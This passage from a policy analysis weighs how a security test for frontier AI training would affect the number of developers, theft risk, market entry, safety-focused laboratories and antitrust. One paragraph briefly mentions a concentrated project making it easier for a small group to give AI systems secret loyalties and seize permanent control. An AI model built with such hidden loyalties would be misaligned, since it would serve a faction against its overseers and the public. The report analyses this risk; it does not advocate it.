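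The model leaves out theft. Its disasters come only from the winner's own AI, so a careful winner whose weights are stolen still counts as a complete success. One can treat security as another precaution that a hurried team neglects, which seems fair given what Ladish thinks it costs, but the formulas would then describe the developers' carelessness, not the thieves' behavior. In the model, the number of teams also has no effect on their capability. In practice, if seven developers closed, their engineers and chips would go elsewhere, perhaps to the other three or abroad. Armstrong and colleagues list unequal enmity and races that unfold over time among the refinements they left out.

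Later work supports part of the result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. It also reports a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. This conflicts with the older model's advice to keep teams ignorant. The likely reason is that teams in the older model choose only once and have no chance to cooperate, whereas firms that agree to go slowly need to see whether the other is doing so.

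Experiments with people suggest that safety choices depend on a developer's position in the race as well as on the number of developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind turned to the unsafe kind. A race with only three developers would still have someone behind.

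### Better security can speed the race

Protection against theft may give developers a reason to hurry. If a developer that loses the race can soon steal the winner's model, the winner's lead is short and losing matters little. Good security makes the lead last, so winning becomes more valuable and losing becomes worse.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody could resist the leader, is less likely than supporters of racing often assume, partly because rivals may attack the leader's systems. That modestly lowers the expected benefit of racing, though a security test that worked would restore some of that benefit.

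The race model can illustrate the size of the effect. Let q be the chance that a loser steals the winning model, and assume that theft brings the loser level without harming the winner. Enmity then falls from e to e(1 − q). Take five teams that know nothing about each other's capability, with µ and e both at 1 and q at 60 per cent. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a strict security test cuts the teams to three and q to 10 per cent, the chance of disaster rises to 63 per cent, because the increase in enmity outweighs the benefit of having fewer teams. These numbers are invented, and the assumption that theft is harmless is far too generous, but the example shows that a security test can lower the risk by reducing the number of teams while raising it by making theft less likely.

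*AI Security Priorities* makes the opposite claim, that stolen weights could erase years of advantage and make the race worse. Both claims can be right. In the version of the model where all capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, and theft shrinks both the lead Δ and the stakes e. Security therefore helps a leader who is far enough ahead to slow down, but it may make a close race more intense. This would mostly affect races between countries, because American developers presumably do not plan to steal each other's models.

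### One Western project or several

A test that only one developer could pass would amount to a national monopoly. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough research note, examines that extreme. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but it is more confident that the answer is unclear than it is in that guess.

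Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from because it would have fewer systems to defend, more money and probably the highest level of government protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a single project much larger than the several it replaced could give thieves more ways in. Forethought is unsure which effects would be stronger. It thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to persist and would have an even stronger motive.

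Its assessment of racing is also mixed. American companies would stop racing each other, though teams inside the project might still compete. Combining their chips could lengthen the American lead and leave time for caution, but China could respond by combining its own. A merger would also remove some benefits of competition, such as companies scrutinising each other's systems and publishing safety research to look more responsible.

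Forethought's deciding objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public and would be closely tied to the government. This would make it easier for a small group to give AI systems secret loyalties and, at the extreme, to seize permanent control. Checks written into the project's charter might help, but Forethought doubts that they would constrain an organisation that already had enormous power.

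A security test would probably leave several developers, so these dangers apply only in part, though they apply more strongly the fewer developers pass. Forethought treats a strict security standard as an alternative to centralisation. It argues that the government could set a very high standard and leave companies to meet it, since the profits at stake would give them reason to try. It also suggests that a central body might have to approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. Both ideas resemble the eligibility test, but Forethought offers them as ways to make it safe enough to keep several projects.

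### Developers the rule cannot reach

An American test would not bind a developer in China, and it would not affect models that anyone can already download. If foreign developers are close behind, excluding a domestic company denies thieves little. It may also help the foreign developers, if the company's engineers go to work for them.

Governments' ability to close this gap depends on how well they can control chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) replies that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Smugglers have moved many advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms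 reduce the number needed. On this view, controls only delay competitors, and the question is how to use that time.

Several groups have measured that window for open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. These figures are for general capability, and the gap can be wider for particular skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open model.

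The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI warned that this result did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model about four months older at hacking, but matched one about six months older overall.

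The true gap may be larger than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests, whose questions developers can study, with private ones, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. All these estimates also compare only released models. A thief inside a developer's network might find a model that the company does not plan to release for months, and so gain more than the measured lag.

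Even so, a lag of months means the strictest test would mostly delay the spread of any given capability. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking tools to benign users. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not yet cover open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

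### When a few months matter

A few months' delay matters very little for fraud, spam and routine hacking, because existing open models are cheap and good enough for much of this work. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost roughly $85 to run with a leading closed model and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

A delay of months matters more for serious cyberattacks, because defenders can use the time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equivalent tools. The repairs must still reach users. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Browser updates can reach millions of machines within days, but a hospital with old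 equipment may need years to install repairs, so four months of extra secrecy would help it little.

Biological weapons are a harder case. Better screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment and faster vaccines all take much longer than four months, so a delay that short is valuable mainly if it recurs with each new generation of models or if a government uses it to start this work. Still, one theft could give a group a dangerous capability before open models offered it, and the group could release a pathogen in that time.

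A lead of months between states could matter most if AI systems come to do most AI research. Each improvement would then speed up the next, and a rival that stole the leading model at the start might skip the decisive part of the race. Thiergart thinks security would matter at that stage even if China had already caught up, because rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage each other's systems, and other states would have their own reasons to attack.

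Having more developers protects a country against sabotage. A thief needs to steal from only one developer, but a saboteur who wants to stop a country's AI work has to hit all of them. If each of three developers has an independent 30 per cent chance of being crippled in a given year, the chance of losing all three is under 3 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a country with a single project.

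## How a security requirement reduces the number of developers

A security requirement can reduce the number of developers even if the law does not limit that number, mainly because of the cost of complying. Shielded rooms, vetted staff and a team that watches for intruders cost about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Developers have to recover this fixed cost from sales, so the higher it is, the fewer developers the market can support.

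### A model of entry

In a standard textbook model, identical firms sell the same product, each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price falls linearly as total sales rise. Each of n firms earns M/(n + 1)² before fixed costs, where M measures the size of the market. This profit shrinks quickly as n grows, because more firms split the market and their competition lowers the price. Firms enter until one more could not cover its fixed cost F, so the number of firms is n = √(M/F) − 1, rounded down.

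For illustration, let M be $100 billion a year. All the figures below are invented.

| Fixed cost per firm | Firms that survive | Profit per firm before fixed cost | Profit per firm after fixed cost | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9 | $1 billion | 0 | $40.5 billion |
| $2.5 billion | 5 | $2.78 billion | $0.28 billion | $34.7 billion |
| $2.8 billion | 4 | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | $32 billion |
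| $4 billion | 4 | $4 billion | 0 | $32 billion |

The last column is the difference between what the product is worth to buyers and what they pay. If a security rule raises the fixed cost from $1 billion to $4 billion, the number of firms falls from nine to four and the mark-up over running costs doubles. Each remaining firm earns four times as much from its sales, but all of it goes towards the fixed cost. Buyers lose $8.5 billion a year, so in this model the rule is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much harm from theft.

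If a government instead issued four licences and left the fixed cost at $1 billion, buyers would pay the same high price and each licensee would keep $3 billion a year. A costly security requirement at least makes developers spend that money on protection, which is a reason to prefer it to a simple cap on the number of developers, provided that the protection works.

### Delay, buildings and suppliers

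Waiting for an inspection can exclude a developer that could afford the security itself. Suppose the fifty-person company rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. The 116-day training run in the earlier illustration would cost about $56 million. Inspectors need to examine the machines the company will train on, so it may have to keep renting them while it waits. A five-week wait would cost about $17 million, and a year's wait would cost about $175 million, more than three times the cost of the run. An incumbent would also have to wait, but it could use its chips to serve paying customers in the meantime.

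The standard may also suit the buildings that incumbents already have. A developer that owns its data centres can plan for the shielded enclaves in the draft SL5 standard, but one that rents part of a shared building cannot rebuild it to add them. An outcome-based rule would be easier for a new entrant to meet in this respect.

Suppliers can exclude a company even when the law does not. A cloud provider or insurer might refuse any customer without a security certificate, for fear of being blamed after a theft. Some suppliers also compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents out computing power and trains its own frontier models. The aluminium industry, which needs huge amounts of electricity, offers an old parallel. *Exclusion and Antitrust* recounts the allegation that in 1914 Alcoa, the dominant American producer, contracted with several power companies to withhold electricity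 from its competitors. Alcoa bought no power from those companies.

### Why an incumbent might welcome the cost

An incumbent can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the theory for a market with a dominant firm and many small ones that take the market price as given. When a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing another unit, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost.

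Suppose the rule adds $20 to the small firms' cost per unit, and that their output and buyers' demand respond equally strongly to price. The dominant firm can then charge $10 more without losing sales. It gains if the rule adds less than $10 to its own average cost.

Salop and Scheffman compare raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out, with no certainty of profiting later. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if nobody leaves the market. They add that a compulsory product standard may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

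Their theory deals mainly with costs that rise with output, but much of the cost of security is fixed. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a firm can profit by raising every firm's fixed costs just enough to push one competitor out, as long as it stays in the market. This holds if each departure raises the remaining firms' profits by more than the previous departure did, as happens in most standard models of competition among a few firms.

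In the table, the fifth firm leaves when the fixed cost rises from $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Each of the other four pays $0.3 billion more, yet its final profit rises from $0.28 billion to $1.2 billion. One of the four would still earn more than before if its own fixed cost rose by $1.2 billion, four times the increase its competitors faced. A firm that could set the fixed cost for every firm would raise it to just over $11 billion, which would leave it alone in the market, earning nearly $14 billion a year.

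This gives some developers a motive to support a strict test, but it doesn't show that any AI company acts on that motive. A developer that supports the test because it fears theft may also profit from the test, so its support is weak evidence of its reasons. A developer that doubts it would pass has a motive to oppose the test. Whether antitrust law permits a company to support a test in order to limit competition is a separate question.

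### When a minimum standard helps

Other economists have found that minimum standards can benefit buyers. Hayne Leland made the classic argument in 1979 that if buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, sellers have little reason to pay for quality, and a legal minimum can keep the worst products off the market. Macedoni reaches a similar result in a model of international trade, where minimum standards and paid certificates can both raise welfare if prices do not rise too much. Leland's argument fits AI security fairly well, since customers cannot inspect a developer's defences.

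Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, showed that a standard can help even when buyers can see quality. In his model, better quality requires a higher fixed cost, and firms compete on both quality and price. A standard forces the low-quality seller to improve. The high-quality seller then improves too, to limit price competition, but it cannot restore the whole quality gap, so price competition still intensifies. Prices fall relative to quality, more people buy, and every buyer is better off. Ronnen considers the case for a standard even stronger when a product's quality also benefits people other than its buyer, as with safety products. Protection against model theft also benefits others, because most of the potential victims of a stolen model are not the developer's customers.

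The result depends on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. Ronnen's model assumes that firms compete on price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that even a mild standard reduces total welfare if firms instead choose how much to sell, as in the entry model above. Pezzino studied three such firms and found that a standard raised average quality but reduced welfare when all of them were domestic. AI developers advertise prices, but a shortage of chips limits how much they can sell, so their market looks more like the one Valletti modelled. The result also depends on enforcement. Chen and Serfes modelled buyers who observe quality imperfectly and low-quality firms that can evade the standard. They found that a standard can then widen the gap in quality between firms, raise prices relative to quality and drive some buyers away.

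The theories also differ on whether firms benefit from a standard. In a model of two firms that both stay in the market, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, found that a standard raises total welfare but reduces industry profits. In Hviid and Olczak's theory, the surviving firms profit because a competitor leaves. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the standard drives a firm out. Lutz and colleagues also found that if the higher-quality firm can commit to its quality before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and welfare falls. An incumbent AI developer that had already built its defences might likewise lead a regulator to lower a security test towards the level of those defences.

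*An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations* used firm-level data from a nationally representative sample of markets and found that minimum standards made firms more likely to leave. When an excessive standard drove out high-quality firms, both the average and the best quality on the market could fall. The equivalent of such a firm in frontier AI would be a careful new laboratory, perhaps one founded to work on safety, with better security than some incumbents but too little revenue to reach SL4.

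### After Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and let economists measure how a costly rule affects market concentration. Most websites use outside companies, or vendors, to supply advertisements, count visitors or host files, and the law made sharing visitors' data with them riskier. Both studies below measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and four equal firms score 2,500.

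*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites through 2018, using software that visited each site as if from France and recorded which vendors the site contacted. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors, and the concentration index had risen by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171. Most sites that dropped a vendor kept the dominant one. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time.

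The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the later figures, because the use of vendors was already growing and they had no good comparison group of unaffected sites. Enforcement was also weak, and regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020.

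*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. The study tracked more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law and six months after it, and allowed for existing trends. The index rose by 16 points, or 1.7 per cent, from 951. Google lost business, but less than its competitors did, and its share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent. The two estimates may differ partly because of their methods. Johnson and colleagues compared particular weeks, while Peukert and colleagues measured departures from a trend, using data collected mainly from servers in California.

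These figures are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in frontier AI. The GDPR excluded no vendor from the market, and starting a web-services company costs very little compared with training a frontier model. If one of five equal AI developers closed, the index would rise from 2,000 to 2,500. Weak enforcement, which may have helped smaller vendors recover, would also be less likely under a test that could stop a training run. The websites' behaviour is a better guide. Many dropped smaller vendors although no regulator had told them which to drop, and the customers and suppliers of AI developers might likewise drop smaller developers after a security law.

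### The queue for cloud certification

US federal agencies use the FedRAMP programme to check the security of cloud services before buying them, and Mitch and colleagues based their SecureAI design on it. By mid-2024, FedRAMP had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, according to a list of updates on its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. An authorisation took more than a year on average, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

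In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, announced a more automated process called FedRAMP 20x. By August it estimated that authorisations took about five weeks. FedRAMP says it cleared the backlog and reports 144 authorisations in the 2025 fiscal year, more than four times the earlier yearly average. Much of the improvement came from staff speeding up the old process. Under the new process, 12 of 26 submissions had won approval by the end of the first pilot and 8 of 14 by the end of the second, with more approvals to follow in both.

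Five weeks probably understates the time a company needs. FedRAMP (2025) gave a similar figure in June, 30 days or less, but it covered only the time from submission to authorisation, not the time a company spent building its defences and preparing its application. The first full certification under the new process came in November 2026, about twenty months after the announcement. Public figures on cost are scarce. In January 2026 FedRAMP invited comments on a proposal about reporting assessment costs, which suggests that even the programme's managers lacked good totals.

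Companies also usually needed a federal agency to sponsor them, and a sponsor is hard to find for a newcomer with no government customers. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (2026) describes a proposal to let companies that were well on the way to certification apply without a sponsor if they submitted everything by 16 December 2026. A security test for AI that relied on a sponsoring agency would similarly favour developers that already sold to the government.

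FedRAMP's record suggests that the number of firms that pass a security test depends heavily on how well the government runs the test. FedRAMP's reforms multiplied approvals within a year, though their effect on security is harder to judge. With so few frontier developers, the queue for an AI test should be much shorter, but few people are qualified to assess defences at SL4. Delay would also hurt AI developers more than cloud companies, which can sell to private customers while they wait for FedRAMP, because a developer waiting for permission to train would have no frontier model to sell.

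### When computing power already keeps firms out

Most companies could not train a frontier model even without a security rule, because they cannot pay for the chips. In the entry model, F already includes the cost of computing power, so the rule's effect depends on how much security adds to F. Suppose F is $3.2 billion and four firms each earn $0.8 billion after paying it. Security that adds 5 per cent to F would drive no firm out. If SL5 took a third of a developer's total budget, as Ladish guessed, it would add 50 per cent to all other costs and raise F to $4.8 billion. The fourth firm would leave, and the other three would each earn $1.45 billion, more than before the rule.

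The model treats all firms as identical, so it understates the difficulty for entrants. An incumbent can pay for security out of its revenue, but an entrant must persuade investors to fund it before there is a product, and they may be reluctant. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that venture capital investment in European technology firms was lower after the GDPR. The companies most at risk are therefore those with enough funding to rent the chips but not enough to also build secure facilities and wait for approval.

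A low threshold would affect many more developers. SAFE-AI's yearly audits would start at 10^23 operations, and a training run of that size would cost about $56,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If meeting SL3 cost a developer $10 million a year, which is only a guess, security would cost about 180 times as much as the computation. For a run of 10^26 operations, the same $10 million would be less than a fifth of the computing cost.

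Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a developer's risk and capacity. On these figures, raising the lower threshold would spare far more developers than relaxing the requirements for the largest models, without weakening those models' protection.

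## Effects on new laboratories founded to work on safety

Two of the best-known AI companies began when researchers left OpenAI after disagreements that involved safety. A security test at the start of training would probably have kept both from building a frontier model in their early years.

### Two companies at their founding

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, who had led safety and policy there, founded Anthropic in early 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). That May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million from investors for research on making large AI systems reliable, steerable and easier to interpret. It planned to focus on research first and release products later.

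A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would have exempted Anthropic, because nobody trained models that large in 2021, but one set at the frontier of the time would have covered it. SL4 was out of reach. Anthropic might have been able to afford SL3, since the $10 million a year guessed earlier is about 8 per cent of the sum it raised. Staffing would have been harder, because SL3 covers insiders and so requires someone other than the engineers to control access to the weights. In a company of about a dozen researchers, the people who train the model usually run the machines too. Ladish's recollection of two part-time security staff in 2022 suggests that Anthropic was still well short of SL3 a year later.

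Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. Its website says it will build a single product, a safe superintelligence (AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field), and advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. By September it had ten employees and $1 billion, which it planned to spend on computing power and hiring, Business Day (2024) reported. The investors paid in cash rather than cloud credits, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). Credits buy only a provider's services, but cash can also pay for guards, locked rooms and security engineers. SSI could therefore have afforded SL3 far more easily than Anthropic, but ten people could hardly have run it while also doing research.

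SSI is unusually secretive. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the company has about 20 people and discourages them from naming it on LinkedIn. Job candidates must put their phones in a signal-blocking cage before entering its offices. These rules protect ideas better than model weights, because they don't stop a hacker who reaches the servers. SSI's small size is a more useful defence, because it has far fewer people to vet than OpenAI or Anthropic, which each had more than a thousand employees at the time.

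By late 2026 SSI had roughly 50 staff and had raised about $8 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). It closely resembles the fifty-person company in the earlier examples but has much more money.

In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit with about $30 million in donations, to build AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. The illustrative run of 10^26 operations would cost $56 million in chip rental alone, so LawZero could not have afforded to train a frontier model even without a security test.

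### Laboratories that train and release nothing

As of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product or paper in 29 months, according to FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch gives an 8 per cent chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42 per cent chance that it will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. It expects SSI to reach a frontier-class model around April 2031, possibly without releasing anything before then. These are one forecaster's estimates about a company that discloses almost nothing.

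A deployment licence would not apply to Safe Superintelligence (SSI) until it wanted to release a model, and some release-stage checks are weaker than a licence. In one framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the government evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline.

Anthropic later said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The public release came in March 2023. A licence required only for deployment would have left the model unprotected in the meantime, when Anthropic had almost no security staff.

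A training licence would apply before SSI's first frontier run, which may be close. In July 2026 SSI said that an investment from the chip maker Nvidia would increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The company explained that its research had become worth scaling up.

The definition of a covered developer matters as much as the stage at which the rules apply. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on an earlier draft of federal legislation, pointed out that SSI could have trained a model above 10^26 operations without telling anyone, because it had no revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in July 2026, closes only part of this gap.

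The bill's registration rule bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This resembles a training licence, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the rule sets no security standard. The rule would also probably not apply to SSI, because a "large" developer must have more than $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer that does not meet both thresholds would not have to publish a plan for protecting its weights or hire an auditor.

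Once SSI began training above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, it would still have to report unauthorised access to its weights within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its training if a catastrophic risk were imminent. But SSI would not have to publish a report on the model until release, and it would not have to tell the government that a run had started.

The bill does not define gross revenues. A company with $1 billion in the bank at 4 per cent interest would earn $50 million in fifteen months, so if interest counts, SSI may already have passed the revenue test. The bill also limits its scope to models that someone makes available or uses in interstate or foreign commerce. SSI's lawyers could argue that a model the company keeps to itself falls outside that scope, although the bill elsewhere covers internal use explicitly.

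### What is lost if they cannot train

A researcher who thinks an employer is reckless can argue, resign, join a competitor or start a new company. Starting a company matters most to people who think every existing developer is making the same mistake. JNS reports that OpenAI's turn towards products after ChatGPT left Ilya Sutskever's team with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI. Three months after he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), he had raised $1 billion. An employer that knows its researchers can leave and fund a new company has a reason to listen to them.

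If a security test ruled out new companies, dissenters could still move to another developer that had passed. They would have a real choice if five developers had passed, but not if only one had. Founders would also find it harder to refuse a buyer. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025, and Gross left for Meta around the same time. Safe Superintelligence (2025) responded to rumours of takeover interest by telling staff and investors that it intended to see its work through. A company that could not legally train its main product would have little reason to refuse an offer, and its researchers might end up working for one of the developers they had tried to avoid.

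New laboratories can also try safety methods that incumbents neglect. Anthropic has published much of its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. JNS reports that Sutskever has told associates his approach differs from OpenAI's, calling it a "different mountain to climb." But SSI has not published any work, so other developers have not yet learned from it.

Anthropic's history is also some evidence that a new laboratory can put pressure on established ones. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied its safeguards to the capabilities of its models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably contributed, but the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

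### Another competitor in the race

Critics say researchers repeatedly leave a developer over safety, found a company that promises to do better, and then become one more competitor under the same commercial pressures. Anthropic's first funding announcement listed building more capable systems among its goals, and the company now competes at the frontier. SSI's founders say their business model protects them from short-term commercial pressure, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a launch. FutureSearch notes that he has softened his original position and now says even his plan involves gradual release.

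In the race model described earlier, adding a sixth team raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 67 per cent when enmity is again 0.5, capability matters little and no team knows anyone's progress. The model may exaggerate the danger from a careful entrant because it gives every team the same motives. It could also understate the danger, because people who found a company out of distrust for the others may feel more enmity than the model assumes, which would give them more reason to cut corners to win.

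Barring these companies from training frontier models would not remove their founders' skills from the field. Many of the eleven people who left OpenAI might have stayed there. Nobody can say whether their safety research would then have made OpenAI more careful, or whether their skills would only have made it faster.

The number of entrants is also growing. FutureSearch tracks six "neolabs", start-ups founded by researchers who left the large developers. If all six reached the frontier, the number of frontier developers would rise from about five to eleven. An exemption for safety laboratories would be a poor way to choose among them, because any start-up can put safety in its mission statement.

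### Which research needs a frontier run

The loss from barring entrants depends partly on how much safety research requires training a frontier model, and a good deal of it does not. When Anthropic raised a further $580 million, it reported progress in working out mathematically how small language models behave, and said that it had begun to understand one kind of behaviour in large ones. Researchers can use open-weight models, which are only months behind the closed frontier, to study how to make models refuse harmful requests or how easily users defeat such safeguards.

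Other work needs access to a frontier model, but somebody else can train it. Examples include testing whether a new model can help with hacking or biological weapons and studying dangers that appear only in the most capable systems. A few studies also require access to the weights, which a developer might provide inside its own secure facility. The researchers then depend on the goodwill of the company they are studying.

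The strongest case for a new developer is that it can do research on training itself. Someone who thinks the standard method produces unsafe models has to train a model differently, and an established company with a successful product may see no reason to let them try. Small experiments can show whether such a method works at all, but it may fail at a larger scale. Anthropic has long argued that some safety methods work only on large models and that some dangers may appear only in very capable ones. The argument is plausible, though it also suits a company that wants to train large models.

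Bengio said at LawZero's launch that the group would start from open-weight models, but that an AI would need to be at least as capable as any system it supervised. He hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. A security test would apply only to training at that scale, when a stolen model would do the most harm.

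### Ways to admit entrants

Lawmakers could keep the test and still give new laboratories a way to enter the field. To compare the extra risk using invented figures, suppose each of five incumbents has a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a year, an entrant with ordinary security has a 30 per cent chance, and the thefts are independent.

| Treatment of the entrant | Chance of at least one theft in the year | What the entrant gives up |
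|---|---|---|
| Barred from training | 23% | Frontier work of its own |
| Passes the test first, with a 5% risk | 26% | Time before its first run |
| Trains in a host's facility, with a 10% risk | 30% | Some independence |
| Gets 90 days to reach a 5% risk | 32% | Little, if it meets the deadline |
| Gets a provisional licence, capped at the level of open-weight models | 46%, but the entrant's model adds little to what thieves can download | The last few months of capability |
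| Gets a full licence with ordinary security | 46% | Nothing |

A provisional licence would let an entrant train models up to a capability limit until it passed the full test. If the limit were set at the level of the best open-weight models, theft would do the public little harm, and the limit would rise as those models improved. The entrant would stay months behind the frontier, which is close enough for much research.

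A laboratory with a new method may overshoot the limit, so a provisional licence would need the same checks during training and the same advance preparation as the staged test described earlier. The limit should also apply separately to dangerous skills, since a model that is average overall could be exceptional at hacking. The limit would not stop anyone from stealing the new method itself.

Giving entrants time to comply is riskier with security requirements than with other rules, because the entrant holds a frontier model while its defences are still weak. If the yearly risk of theft were 30 per cent, the chance of theft from that entrant alone would be 51 per cent over a two-year grace period. The FRONTIER Act would give companies 90 days, which is short enough to limit the exposure, but in that time they would have to register and write a safety plan, not put up buildings and vet staff.

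Lawmakers could instead announce the requirement early and let entrants prepare before their first frontier run. Almost 23 months passed between SSI raising its first billion dollars and the Nvidia announcement. If a law in 2024 had required SL3 before frontier training, SSI could have built its defences in that time, presumably before it had frontier weights to protect. Early notice would not increase the risk of theft, but it would help only founders whose investors will pay for security before they see results.

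A host could supply the secure building, storage and network, while the new laboratory supplied the researchers and the training method. Thieves could still target the laboratory's staff, and a successful attack on the host might expose several developers at once. The choice of host would also matter to a laboratory founded in protest. In 2021 Microsoft was both a major cloud provider and OpenAI's largest corporate backer. If it had run the only approved facility, Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, would have needed Microsoft's permission to use it. A publicly owned facility, or a rule that hosts must accept any qualified customer, would reduce that dependence.

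## American antitrust law and safety standards that exclude rivals

Congress has not made security a condition of training, but the companies that own the chips could impose that condition themselves. Suppose the five leading developers and the largest cloud companies set up a certification body. The cloud companies promise to rent out computing power for runs above 10^26 operations only to holders of its certificate, which requires SL3. A fifty-person company has the money for its run and thinks its defences are good enough. The body twice refuses to certify it, and every large cloud company then refuses its order.

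The excluded company could sue under American antitrust law. The Supreme Court has never ruled on an agreement like this in AI, but it has decided several cases about trade bodies whose standards shut out a company.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as a ban on unreasonable restraints. A company that proves a violation can recover three times its losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes.

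Price fixing, bid rigging and agreements to divide up customers are illegal per se, so the plaintiff only has to prove the agreement, and the defendants may not argue that it did some good. Judges examine most other agreements under the rule of reason, and Ohio v. American Express (2018) sets out the steps. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement substantially harmed competition in some market. The defendants then offer a justification that concerns competition, such as a better or cheaper product. If they have one, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit. Plaintiffs usually lose at the first step, so the judge's choice of method matters a great deal.

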